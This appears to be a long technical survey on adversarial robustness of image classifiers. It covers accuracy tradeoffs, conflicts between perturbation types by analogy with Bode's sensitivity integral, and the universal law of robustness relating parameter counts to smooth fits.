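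The certified networks could fit all the training images robustly but failed on new ones, so capacity was not the limit. Depending on the loss function, a single design reached either 93.2 per cent standard accuracy with no certified robustness, or 76.8 per cent standard accuracy and 61.7 per cent certified robust accuracy. No tested setting did well on both standard and certified robust accuracy.

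### Changing the training method

Better methods have also raised both accuracies without extra data. On RobustBench, a 2018 WideResNet-34-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 has 87.1 per cent standard accuracy and 44.0 per cent robust accuracy. A 2022 model with the same architecture, trained with a better image augmentation strategy, reaches 88.7 and 57.8 per cent.

Two recent methods start from the suspicion that adversarial training constrains the network too tightly on some images. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared a robustly trained ResNet-18's output scores before and after an attack. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed, the opposite of what they expected. Wang and Liu infer that the network already treats these altered images as nearly identical to the originals, and that the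 attacks succeed because the decision boundary lies too close. If so, training the network to make the outputs even more similar would complicate the boundary without moving it farther from the images.

Their method, RPAT, adds a term to the training loss that asks the output to change steadily along the path from the original image $x$ to its altered version $x + \Delta$:

$$\lVert h(x + \alpha\Delta) - h(x)\rVert = \alpha\,\lVert h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

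where $h$ is the network's internal response. A quarter of the way along the path, the response should have moved a quarter of the total distance. The predicted label should still stay the same.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected final robustness, and suitable weakening improved standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images instead destroyed much of the robustness. Adversarial training therefore gives up some accuracy without gaining robustness. Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for the vulnerable images. It also attacks two differently cropped or flipped copies of each image, blends the results, and trains the network so that its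 prediction for the blend matches the corresponding mixture of its predictions for the two copies.

Wang and Liu report that RPAT improved both clean and robust accuracy and outperformed four common methods and 12 recent ones. Wang and colleagues report similar results for RAAT compared with four common methods and 14 others. Both groups tested fairly small networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so their gains may not carry over to networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

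Combining networks is another way to reduce the accuracy lost to robust training. MixedNUTS, a 2024 RobustBench entry, mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. It has 95.2 per cent standard and 69.7 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3 and 70.7 for the 2023 network in the table. On ImageNet, a version of it reaches 81.5 and 58.5 per cent, which is 2.9 points more accurate and 1.2 points less robust than the best Swin-L. These mixtures still trade standard accuracy against robust accuracy, but at a better rate than TRADES did.

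### Whether the cost reaches zero

The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that the accuracy loss from robust training shrinks with more data and computation. Accuracy and robustness rose together, which is evidence against a fixed limit on the two at the levels reached so far. The results fit equally well with a loss that eventually disappears and with one that levels off at a percentage point or two, as the smooth distributions of Morris and colleagues allow.

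To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images twice, once ordinarily and once robustly, and repeat this with ever larger training sets and networks. If the difference in standard accuracy levelled off above zero, that would suggest that the data force a tradeoff. The perturbations would have to be small enough that people still give every altered image its original label, since otherwise a network would be marked wrong for answering correctly.

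Even after many such runs, a small remaining difference would be open to interpretation. Researchers could help resolve it by using images from a generator with known label probabilities, which would let them estimate the highest possible standard accuracy and check whether a robust classifier reaches it. The result would apply to photographs only as far as they resemble the generator's images.

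## Whether hardening a model against one perturbation weakens it against another

Robust training now lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's standard accuracy by only a few points. But adversarial training protects a network against one set of perturbations, and it may make the network easier to fool with changes outside that set. Conservation of fragility is the claim that hardening a network against some perturbations always weakens it against others. The idea comes from control theory, where it is a theorem under certain conditions.

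### Bode's integral

A feedback controller measures a machine's error and acts to reduce it, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Some disturbances come and go slowly, such as long hills, and others quickly, such as gusts of wind. The sensitivity $|S(\omega)|$ is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance with frequency $\omega$. At a sensitivity of 0.1 the controller removes nine tenths of the effect, and at 2 it doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that, for a large class of systems,

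$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

If feedback halves disturbances across one band of frequencies, it must double them across another band of the same width, or amplify them by less across a wider one. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

For a motor that holds an arm at a set angle, $S = 1/(1+L)$. The loop gain $L = K/(s(s+1))$ is the combined response of the controller and motor, where $s = i\omega$ and $K$ is how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

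| Reaction strength $K$ | Slow disturbance ($\omega = 0.1$) | Worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiplied by 0.10 | multiplied by 1.5, at $\omega \approx 1.2$ |
| 10 | multiplied by 0.01 | multiplied by 3.4, at $\omega \approx 3.2$ |

The stronger controller is ten times better against slow disturbances and more than twice as bad at its worst frequency.

The total is zero only under the assumptions that Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) set out in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*. The system must be linear and must not change over time, the loop with feedback must be stable, and the machine must not be unstable without feedback. The loop gain must also fall at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. If the machine is unstable on its own, the total is positive, so amplification outweighs suppression. If the loop gain falls only as $1/\omega$, the total can be negative,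 which means feedback suppresses more than it amplifies. In one of their examples it is $-\pi/2$. They show that the total depends on how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use the same mathematics to explain why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. They prove a lower limit on how much a person must amplify errors in what they see. For a light stick of effective length $l$, watched near the top, the worst-case amplification is at least about $e^{\tau\sqrt{g/l}}$, where $\tau$ is the reaction delay and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is about 2.6 for a length of 1 metre and 6.5 for 25 centimetres. Skill cannot lower this limit, but a longer stick or a quicker reaction does.

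Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent of Bode's integral for classifiers. Such a conservation law would have to hold accuracy fixed, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is insensitive to every perturbation. Bode's integral also covers every possible disturbance to a linear system, because any disturbance is a sum of frequencies, but researchers have no comparable list of every way a photograph can change. They have instead proved that certain pairs of perturbations conflict.

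### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Most experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the change to each pixel. An $\ell_1$ limit instead caps the sum of the changes across all pixels, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier does better than guessing on average across them.

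They prove that no model can be robust under both limits on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, suppose one attacker can change every feature by 0.06 and another can make changes that total 2.

| Classifier | No attack | Every feature by up to 0.06 | Total change up to 2 | Average of the two attacks |
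|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

A change of 2 is enough to turn the first feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but it moves the average of the weak features by only 0.0002.

No other classifier can do better. Suppose the $\ell_1$ attacker always reverses the first feature, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker always shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. An input labelled $+1$ under the $\ell_1$ attack then usually has a first feature of $-1$ and weak features that lean towards $+1$. An input labelled $-1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack has exactly the same distribution. Because the two inputs need different answers, any accuracy a classifier gains on one it loses on the other, so its average accuracy across the two attacks cannot exceed 50 per cent. As with the other theorems about this distribution,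 neither a larger model nor more data changes the result.

The result depends on how much change each attack is allowed. If the total change must stay below 1, an attacker can no longer reverse the first feature, and a classifier that uses only that feature is 95 per cent accurate under both attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for small rotations and shifts of the image. They arrange the features in a grid, where the first feature varies a little around the label and the attacker can move it to any of $N$ positions. If a classifier ignores those positions and relies on the rest of the grid, an $\ell_\infty$ attack on the weak features fools it. If it relies on the first feature, the attacker can hide that feature among the others. The average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2$ minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give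 49 positions, for which $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.14, so the bound falls slightly short of a complete tradeoff.

### The cost on real images

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against two or three attacks at once. One of their methods runs every attack on each image and trains on the most damaging result. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the accuracy when the attacker may use whichever of two attacks works on each image. The $\ell_\infty$ attack could change each color value in a pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

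| Attacks used in training | Union of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | Union of $\ell_\infty$ and rotations with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| The stronger of the two on each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ceiling without any conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The ceiling on union accuracy is the accuracy that separate networks reach against the harder of the two attacks. Training against both types left accuracy about 5 points below this ceiling here, and Tramèr and Boneh report that the extra error is usually 5 to 10 points. That loss is small compared with the gain from adding the second attack to $\ell_\infty$ training, which raised union accuracy by 45 points in one case and 57 in the other. Most of the weakness to the second attack therefore disappeared without an equal weakness appearing against the first.

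The networks trained on both attacks also reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to resist both attacks on those images. They failed on new images, as robust networks generally do. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that they memorized more because they did not learn features that are robust to both attacks. A program could detect rotated or shifted images by the black pixels at their edges and pass them to the network that specializes in rotations, but the combined network did not learn this easy solution.

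The worst result came from handwritten digits. Networks trained separately against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks resisted them well (an $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance), but one network trained against all three was only about 50 per cent accurate under attack. Training caused part of the failure. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which defeats the $\ell_\infty$ attack. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can still push a few pixels past that threshold, but the loss is flat below it, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. The training attacks therefore failed, the training loss fell, and the network looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that use no gradients.

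Attackers can also combine perturbations. A network with 65.7 per cent union accuracy dropped to 56.0 per cent accuracy when an attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change, and on digits the same combination lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had much less effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

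### Fog, contrast and the frequencies of an image

Random corruptions give a broader test because a benchmark can include many kinds. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They expected a model protected against adversarial changes to be protected against noise too, and vice versa, because in high dimensions even a small error rate on noisy copies of an image usually means that a misclassified input lies close to the image.

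Adversarial training made a network more accurate on noisy images, and training with random noise made it somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks. Both methods also raised average accuracy on the benchmark, but they did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast changes. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.66 per cent after ordinary training and 55.29 per cent after adversarial training.

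Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on image frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes of brightness and colour and high frequencies carry fine detail. Noise adds a lot of fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter the broad pattern. To measure how much a network depends on each frequency, the researchers added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same total strength, and recorded the errors.

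The ordinary network was sensitive to waves of every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training and training with noise made networks far less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When noise was confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. Networks can classify ImageNet photographs with over 50 per cent accuracy from fine detail that people can barely see. Hardening a network against noise discourages it from using this detail, so it depends more on the broad pattern, which fog disturbs.

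According to the explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog, but Yin and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a network on noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's simulated fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent on the mildest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent on the most severe. The researchers suspect that a network needs low frequencies because natural images contain most of their information there.

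Training against noise can also fail on a slightly different version of the same noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with random noise on the severest noise in the benchmark. The network was 57 per cent accurate when they added the noise directly, but 10 per cent accurate on the benchmark's own images, which had been saved as compressed files and look almost the same to people.

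### Too much sensitivity or too much invariance

A network can also become too insensitive, so that its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an image that exploits this an invariance adversarial example. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classify it as a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that robustly trained networks are more vulnerable to such examples than ordinary ones.

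The conflict arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Suppose that the smallest change that alters an image's class has size $\varepsilon^*$, and that some larger changes do not alter it. A network robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ may still be fooled by one of those larger changes, while a network robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must misclassify the image whose class really has changed. A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

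They made their examples by taking a digit, finding the most similar training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moving the pixels towards it within the allowed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, the automatic method changed people's answer on 37 per cent of digits and the hand edits on 88 per cent.

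One network tested on these digits has a mathematical guarantee that it keeps the correct label on 87 per cent of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96 per cent of the automatically generated examples, but it agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them and on 12 per cent of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee covers changes that alter the correct answer, though the proof itself is sound.

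Networks trained with larger perturbation limits were more robust in the usual sense but agreed less often with people on the altered digits. When changes within a limit of 0.3 had altered people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new label 33 per cent of the time and an adversarially trained one never did, though these figures rest on a few dozen images at most. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as attacked ones reduced the disagreement, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary one.

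Enlarging $\varepsilon$ exchanges one kind of error for another, which is the closest that classifiers come to the waterbed effect. However, a perfect classifier would make neither error, so the exchange comes from training with a fixed pixel limit. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because networks resist large changes only on digits, and they expect the same conflict on photographs once networks become robust enough. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people misread some altered CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the conflict already arises for a few photographs at the limit of 8 steps.

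### Training on many changes at once

Hardening a model shifts its fragility elsewhere when the method targets one family of changes. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations that a search procedure selected for standard accuracy. They removed the brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark contains both. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

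| Test images | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

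The contrast figures cannot be compared with those of Ford and colleagues, whose ordinary network was more accurate at the most severe level than this one was on average.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on unaltered images and on every corruption except pixelation. This is evidence, at least within the benchmark, against the idea that reducing one sensitivity always raises another by as much. However, when Yin and colleagues tested the networks with single waves, the AutoAugment network was still worse than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

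In the appendix to the same paper, the researchers trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on the missing corruption was higher than after ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases, though by less than a point for fog, and fell by about a point for brightness. The test is easier than it looks because several of the corruptions are similar, with three kinds of noise and four of blur. But contrast resembles few of the others, and accuracy on it was still 90.2 per cent, against 82.3 after ordinary training.

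In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) tested AugMix on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of an image and trains the network to answer consistently. It lowered the error on unaltered images from 12.2 to 11.8 per cent and on corrupted images from 49.9 to 40.9 per cent. Adding a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring values in the network's first layer cut the corruption error further, to 35.9 per cent, but it raised the error on unaltered images to 14.8 per cent and also increased the error on low-frequency corruptions. They then trained one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, and averaged their predictions. On the full ImageNet benchmark, the pair improved on corrupted images without losing accuracy on unaltered ones.

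Researchers have slowly raised union accuracy against worst-case attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialized subnetworks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 18.2 per cent, against 15.9 for the better of two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet it was 39.7 per cent against 37.5. Accuracy on unaltered images and under each separate attack also rose. *S2O* (2026), which extends an existing method with a term based on the statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two settings of the perturbation limits. These gains are a few points on low scores, but they do not come from trading protection against one attack for protection against another.

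Some published union accuracies are not comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but the term usually means the share of inputs classified correctly under both. A network that scores 70 per cent under one attack and 30 under the other would have a union accuracy of 50 per cent by the paper's definition and at most 30 by the usual one.

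*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* measures the conflicts directly.

This 2025 paper briefly trained a network further on each of 21 attacks in turn, recording each time how its accuracy changed under the others. Training on pixel-limited attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks weakened the network against pixel-limited ones. A conservation law would predict losses in both directions. Some of the losses may be temporary, because each stage lasted only three passes through the data, and training on one attack even lowered accuracy against that same attack.

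### What would settle the question

The strict form of conservation of fragility is probably false for image classifiers. Training against one narrow family of changes often makes a model weaker against others, and for some distributions and attack sizes a tradeoff is unavoidable. But broader training has reduced errors on nearly all tested changes at once, though the resulting models usually score a few points lower on each change than models trained against it alone. It is still unclear whether broader training weakens models against untested changes.

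Whether adversarial training makes a network less fragile overall also depends on how the errors are combined. It raised average accuracy over the corruptions in Yin and colleagues' table from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent. The benchmark's own score, however, divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios, and by that score adversarial training was 8 per cent worse than ordinary training. Its error on brightness changes rose from 5 to 13 per cent, a ratio of 2.6, while its error on shot noise fell from 32 to 17 per cent, a ratio of 0.5. A network can beat ordinary training under every weighting only if it does at least as well on every corruption, and AutoAugment did worse on one.

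The gradient of a network's output with respect to the image measures how strongly the output reacts to a very small change in each pixel. Splitting the gradient into frequencies preserves its length, so the sum of the squared sensitivities over all frequencies is a natural measure of total sensitivity and a rough counterpart of Bode's integral. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) compute this split in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, but they report each band as a share of the total. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so when one band's share falls, another's must rise, even if the network has become less sensitive at every frequency. Comparing the undivided sum before and after hardening, in networks with equal standard accuracy, would show whether the total had changed.

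The gradient gives little information about large changes such as fog. To study those, researchers could list many different kinds of change, train a network on a random half, test it on the other half, and repeat with different halves. They would need to compare it with an ordinary network of the same standard accuracy and report the error on each change as well as the average. If fragility is conserved, gains on the training half should come with matching losses on the test half, whereas if it is reducible, those losses should shrink as the training half becomes more varied.

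## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network might become less sensitive to every kind of change at once if it had more parameters. Fitting the training data with a smooth function, whose output changes little between nearby inputs, takes many more parameters than just fitting the data. Under certain assumptions about the data, it takes roughly d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions.

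### One neuron per example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured this for networks with one hidden layer. Their data consist of $n$ inputs of length 1 that point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, with labels of $+1$ or $-1$ set by coin flips. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit such labels. According to the conjecture, any network with $k$ neurons that fits them has a Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, of at least

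$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}},$$

where $c$ is a fixed number. The smallest network that fits the labels, with $n/d$ neurons, would therefore have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping the constant from growing with $d$ would take about one neuron per example.

With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to construct:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\,y_i \max(x_i \cdot x - 0.9,\; 0).$$

At the training input $x_i$, the $i$-th neuron contributes $10\,y_i(1-0.9) = y_i$. The other neurons contribute nothing, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The slope is at most 10 for any $d$.

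Bubeck and colleagues trained networks of both sizes on such data for a range of dimensions $d$ and recorded the steepest slope among randomly drawn points. The slope stayed roughly constant with $k = n$ and grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$ with $k = 10n/d$. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when $n$ is about as large as $d$.

### The universal law

Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so $k$ neurons have about $p = kd$ parameters, and $\sqrt{n/k}$ equals $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of this form for almost any family of models with $p$ parameters, including deep networks. Up to logarithmic factors,

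$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2 - \kappa \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input. A model that captured the true relation between inputs and labels would have an average squared error of about $\sigma^2$. A lower training error means the model has memorized some of the noise, and $\kappa$ measures how much. With high probability over the draw of the data, the bound holds for every model in the family at once.

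The theorem has four conditions:

1. The labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and are noisy, so $\sigma^2 > 0$. Without noise, the true relation might itself be smooth, and a small model could then fit the data smoothly.
2. The examples are independent, and the inputs follow an isoperimetric distribution, on which every smooth function is nearly constant. A mixture of several such distributions, for instance one per class, also qualifies if there are few of them compared with $n$.
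3. The parameters are bounded (their size may grow only polynomially with $n$ and $d$), and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
4. The dimension $d$ is large compared with $L^2\sigma^2/\kappa^2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant in question. Without this condition, the bound loses the factor $1/\sigma$.

The isoperimetry condition requires that, for any bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

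$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that describes the distribution. The output therefore rarely strays from its average by much more than $L\sqrt{c/d}$. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, as do bell-shaped clouds.

The limit on the weights is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of up to $2^d/100$ coin-flip labels, with a Lipschitz constant of only order $d^{3/2}$. This one parameter can replace many ordinary ones because it can be very large, and its value selects one function from an enormous list.

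### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof is easiest to follow with coin-flip labels, for which $\sigma^2 = 1$.

1. Fitting noise means correlating with it. Since $y_i^2 = 1$, the average squared error equals $1 - 2\,\overline{yf} + \overline{f^2}$, where the bars denote averages over the training set. If this is at most $1-\kappa$, then $\overline{yf}$ is at least $\kappa/2$.
2. A fixed smooth function almost never does that. Choose $f$ before flipping the coins. By isoperimetry with $c = 1$, its outputs differ from their mean by only about $L/\sqrt d$. Multiplying these differences by random signs and averaging $n$ of them gives a typical size of $L/\sqrt{nd}$. The probability that the average reaches $\kappa/2$ is about $e^{-\kappa^2 nd/(8L^2)}$. (The mean of $f$ contributes almost nothing, because the labels themselves average to nearly zero.)
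3. A family of $N$ such functions has at most $N$ times this probability of containing one that fits.
4. A model with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like a finite family. If each parameter can take 1,000 values that make a noticeable difference, then $N = 1{,}000^p \approx e^{6.9p}$.

For the family to have a realistic chance of fitting the labels, $6.9p$ must be at least $\kappa^2nd/(8L^2)$. Solving for $L$ gives a lower bound proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{nd/p}$. The argument is nearly the same if the labels also contain a real signal, because the noise is uncorrelated with that signal too.

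### The formula for small photographs

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images with $d = 3{,}072$ values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the shortest distance over which a function with that Lipschitz constant could go from $-1$ to $+1$, in units where inputs have length about 1.

| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Shortest distance from $-1$ to $+1$ |
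|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.16 |
| 36 million | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The third row is about the size of the WideResNet-28-10 on the robustness leaderboard. Two random inputs are about 1.41 apart, so any function that fits opposite labels on them exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.41. The formula falls below that level at around 77 million parameters, after which it no longer tightens this bound.

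The table shows how the bound scales, but its entries are not thresholds. In the proof sketch, a function with $L = 1$ has a probability of about $e^{-4.8\text{ million}}$ of halving the error on coin-flip labels ($\kappa = 0.5$), so the argument rules out such a fit only for families with fewer than about 700,000 parameters. Rigorous constants give an even weaker bound. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, though he did not try to optimize them. For a perfect fit with 50,000 parameters and $c = 1$, his lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.055, which is less than any exact fit needs anyway. The reliable part of the theorem is that quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound.

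### Effective dimension

Photographs occupy only a small part of their pixel space. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary. Bubeck and Sellke hope that their law holds with this number in place of $d$, and they prove it for data spread over certain curved surfaces.

For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions. Using a range of 15 to 150 dimensions, they predict that a smooth fit needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. They compare this with adversarial training experiments by Madry and others, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10 per cent, the level of guessing, to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. The predicted range overlaps with the experimental one, and is closer to it than the old rule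 of one parameter per example.

The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge. They treat an error of a couple of per cent as the noise level, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images, not the training fit. The attacker could also change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, whereas the theorem concerns straight-line distance. Finally, the range spans a factor of ten, which makes it easy to hit.

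"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumes that ImageNet's 14 million images, each with about 200,000 values, have an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000. It estimates that a smooth fit would then need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that people had trained robustly had 100 million to 1 billion. The paper suggests that the lack of good robust ImageNet models may simply be due to networks being too small.

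This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size that already existed. The spread of the data matters too. A function with a given Lipschitz constant varies less on a smaller sphere, so on a sphere of radius $r$, $d$ dimensions count as $d/r^2$. A radius of 0.1 would turn 40 dimensions into 4,000 and raise the requirement to 56 billion parameters. Nobody knows the right radius. The usual ImageNet benchmark also has only about 1.3 million training images, which lowers all these parameter counts about tenfold.

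### What the bound leaves open

The law is a necessary condition, so enough parameters do not guarantee a smooth model. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, show this by comparing two simplified kinds of network trained to fit noisy data exactly. They measure sensitivity as the length of a test input times the length of the output's gradient there. In a random-features model, training adjusts only the output layer, and the first layer keeps its random starting values. They prove that, for many common activation functions and high-dimensional data, this model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many parameters it has. The other kind approximates a network whose weights move only slightly during training. If its activation function is even ($\psi(-t) = \psi(t)$), its sensitivity matches the law's lower bound. Whether extra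 parameters produce smoothness therefore depends on the architecture and training method.

A smooth fit can also be useless. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by storing all the training examples, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and using

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\lVert x - x_i\rVert)\, y_i,$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. This function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But new random inputs lie about 1.41 from all the stored ones, so its output for them is zero.

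The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no data lie, so a large constant also does not imply that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The steep parts of such a function are in regions that inputs almost never reach.

For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant can also mislead because multiplying a network's scores by 10 makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which depends only on the predictions. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that if a classifier fits its training data below the lowest error its family can achieve on new data, this average distance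 is at most $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, up to constants. With one parameter per CIFAR-10 image, that expression is about 0.02 for inputs of length 1. The average distance is much more closely related to robust accuracy than a global Lipschitz constant is, but it can be large even when many inputs lie right next to the boundary.

Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training fit, smoothness and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. If a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits its training labels exactly, an attacker who can move inputs by a distance $\rho$ can cause a squared error of at most $(L\rho)^2$ on the training set. On new data, the average squared error is at least $\sigma^2$ even without an attack. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the attacked training error is at most 0.01,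 while the error on new data is at least 0.04. A smooth model that has memorized noise can therefore appear more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check for photographs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop it and require only that inputs be bounded. The lower bound then loses its factor of $\sqrt d$ and falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. They conclude that about one parameter per example may be enough, and they cite reports that a model with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. However, a weaker lower bound does not show that smaller models suffice. It also covers distributions that are easy to fit, and the stronger bound still applies to isoperimetric ones.

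Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size, because a bounded region eventually fills up with examples that have conflicting labels. For CIFAR-10 with all 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, which is too small to be informative. With 10 effective dimensions it would be about 3, and adding parameters could not lower it.

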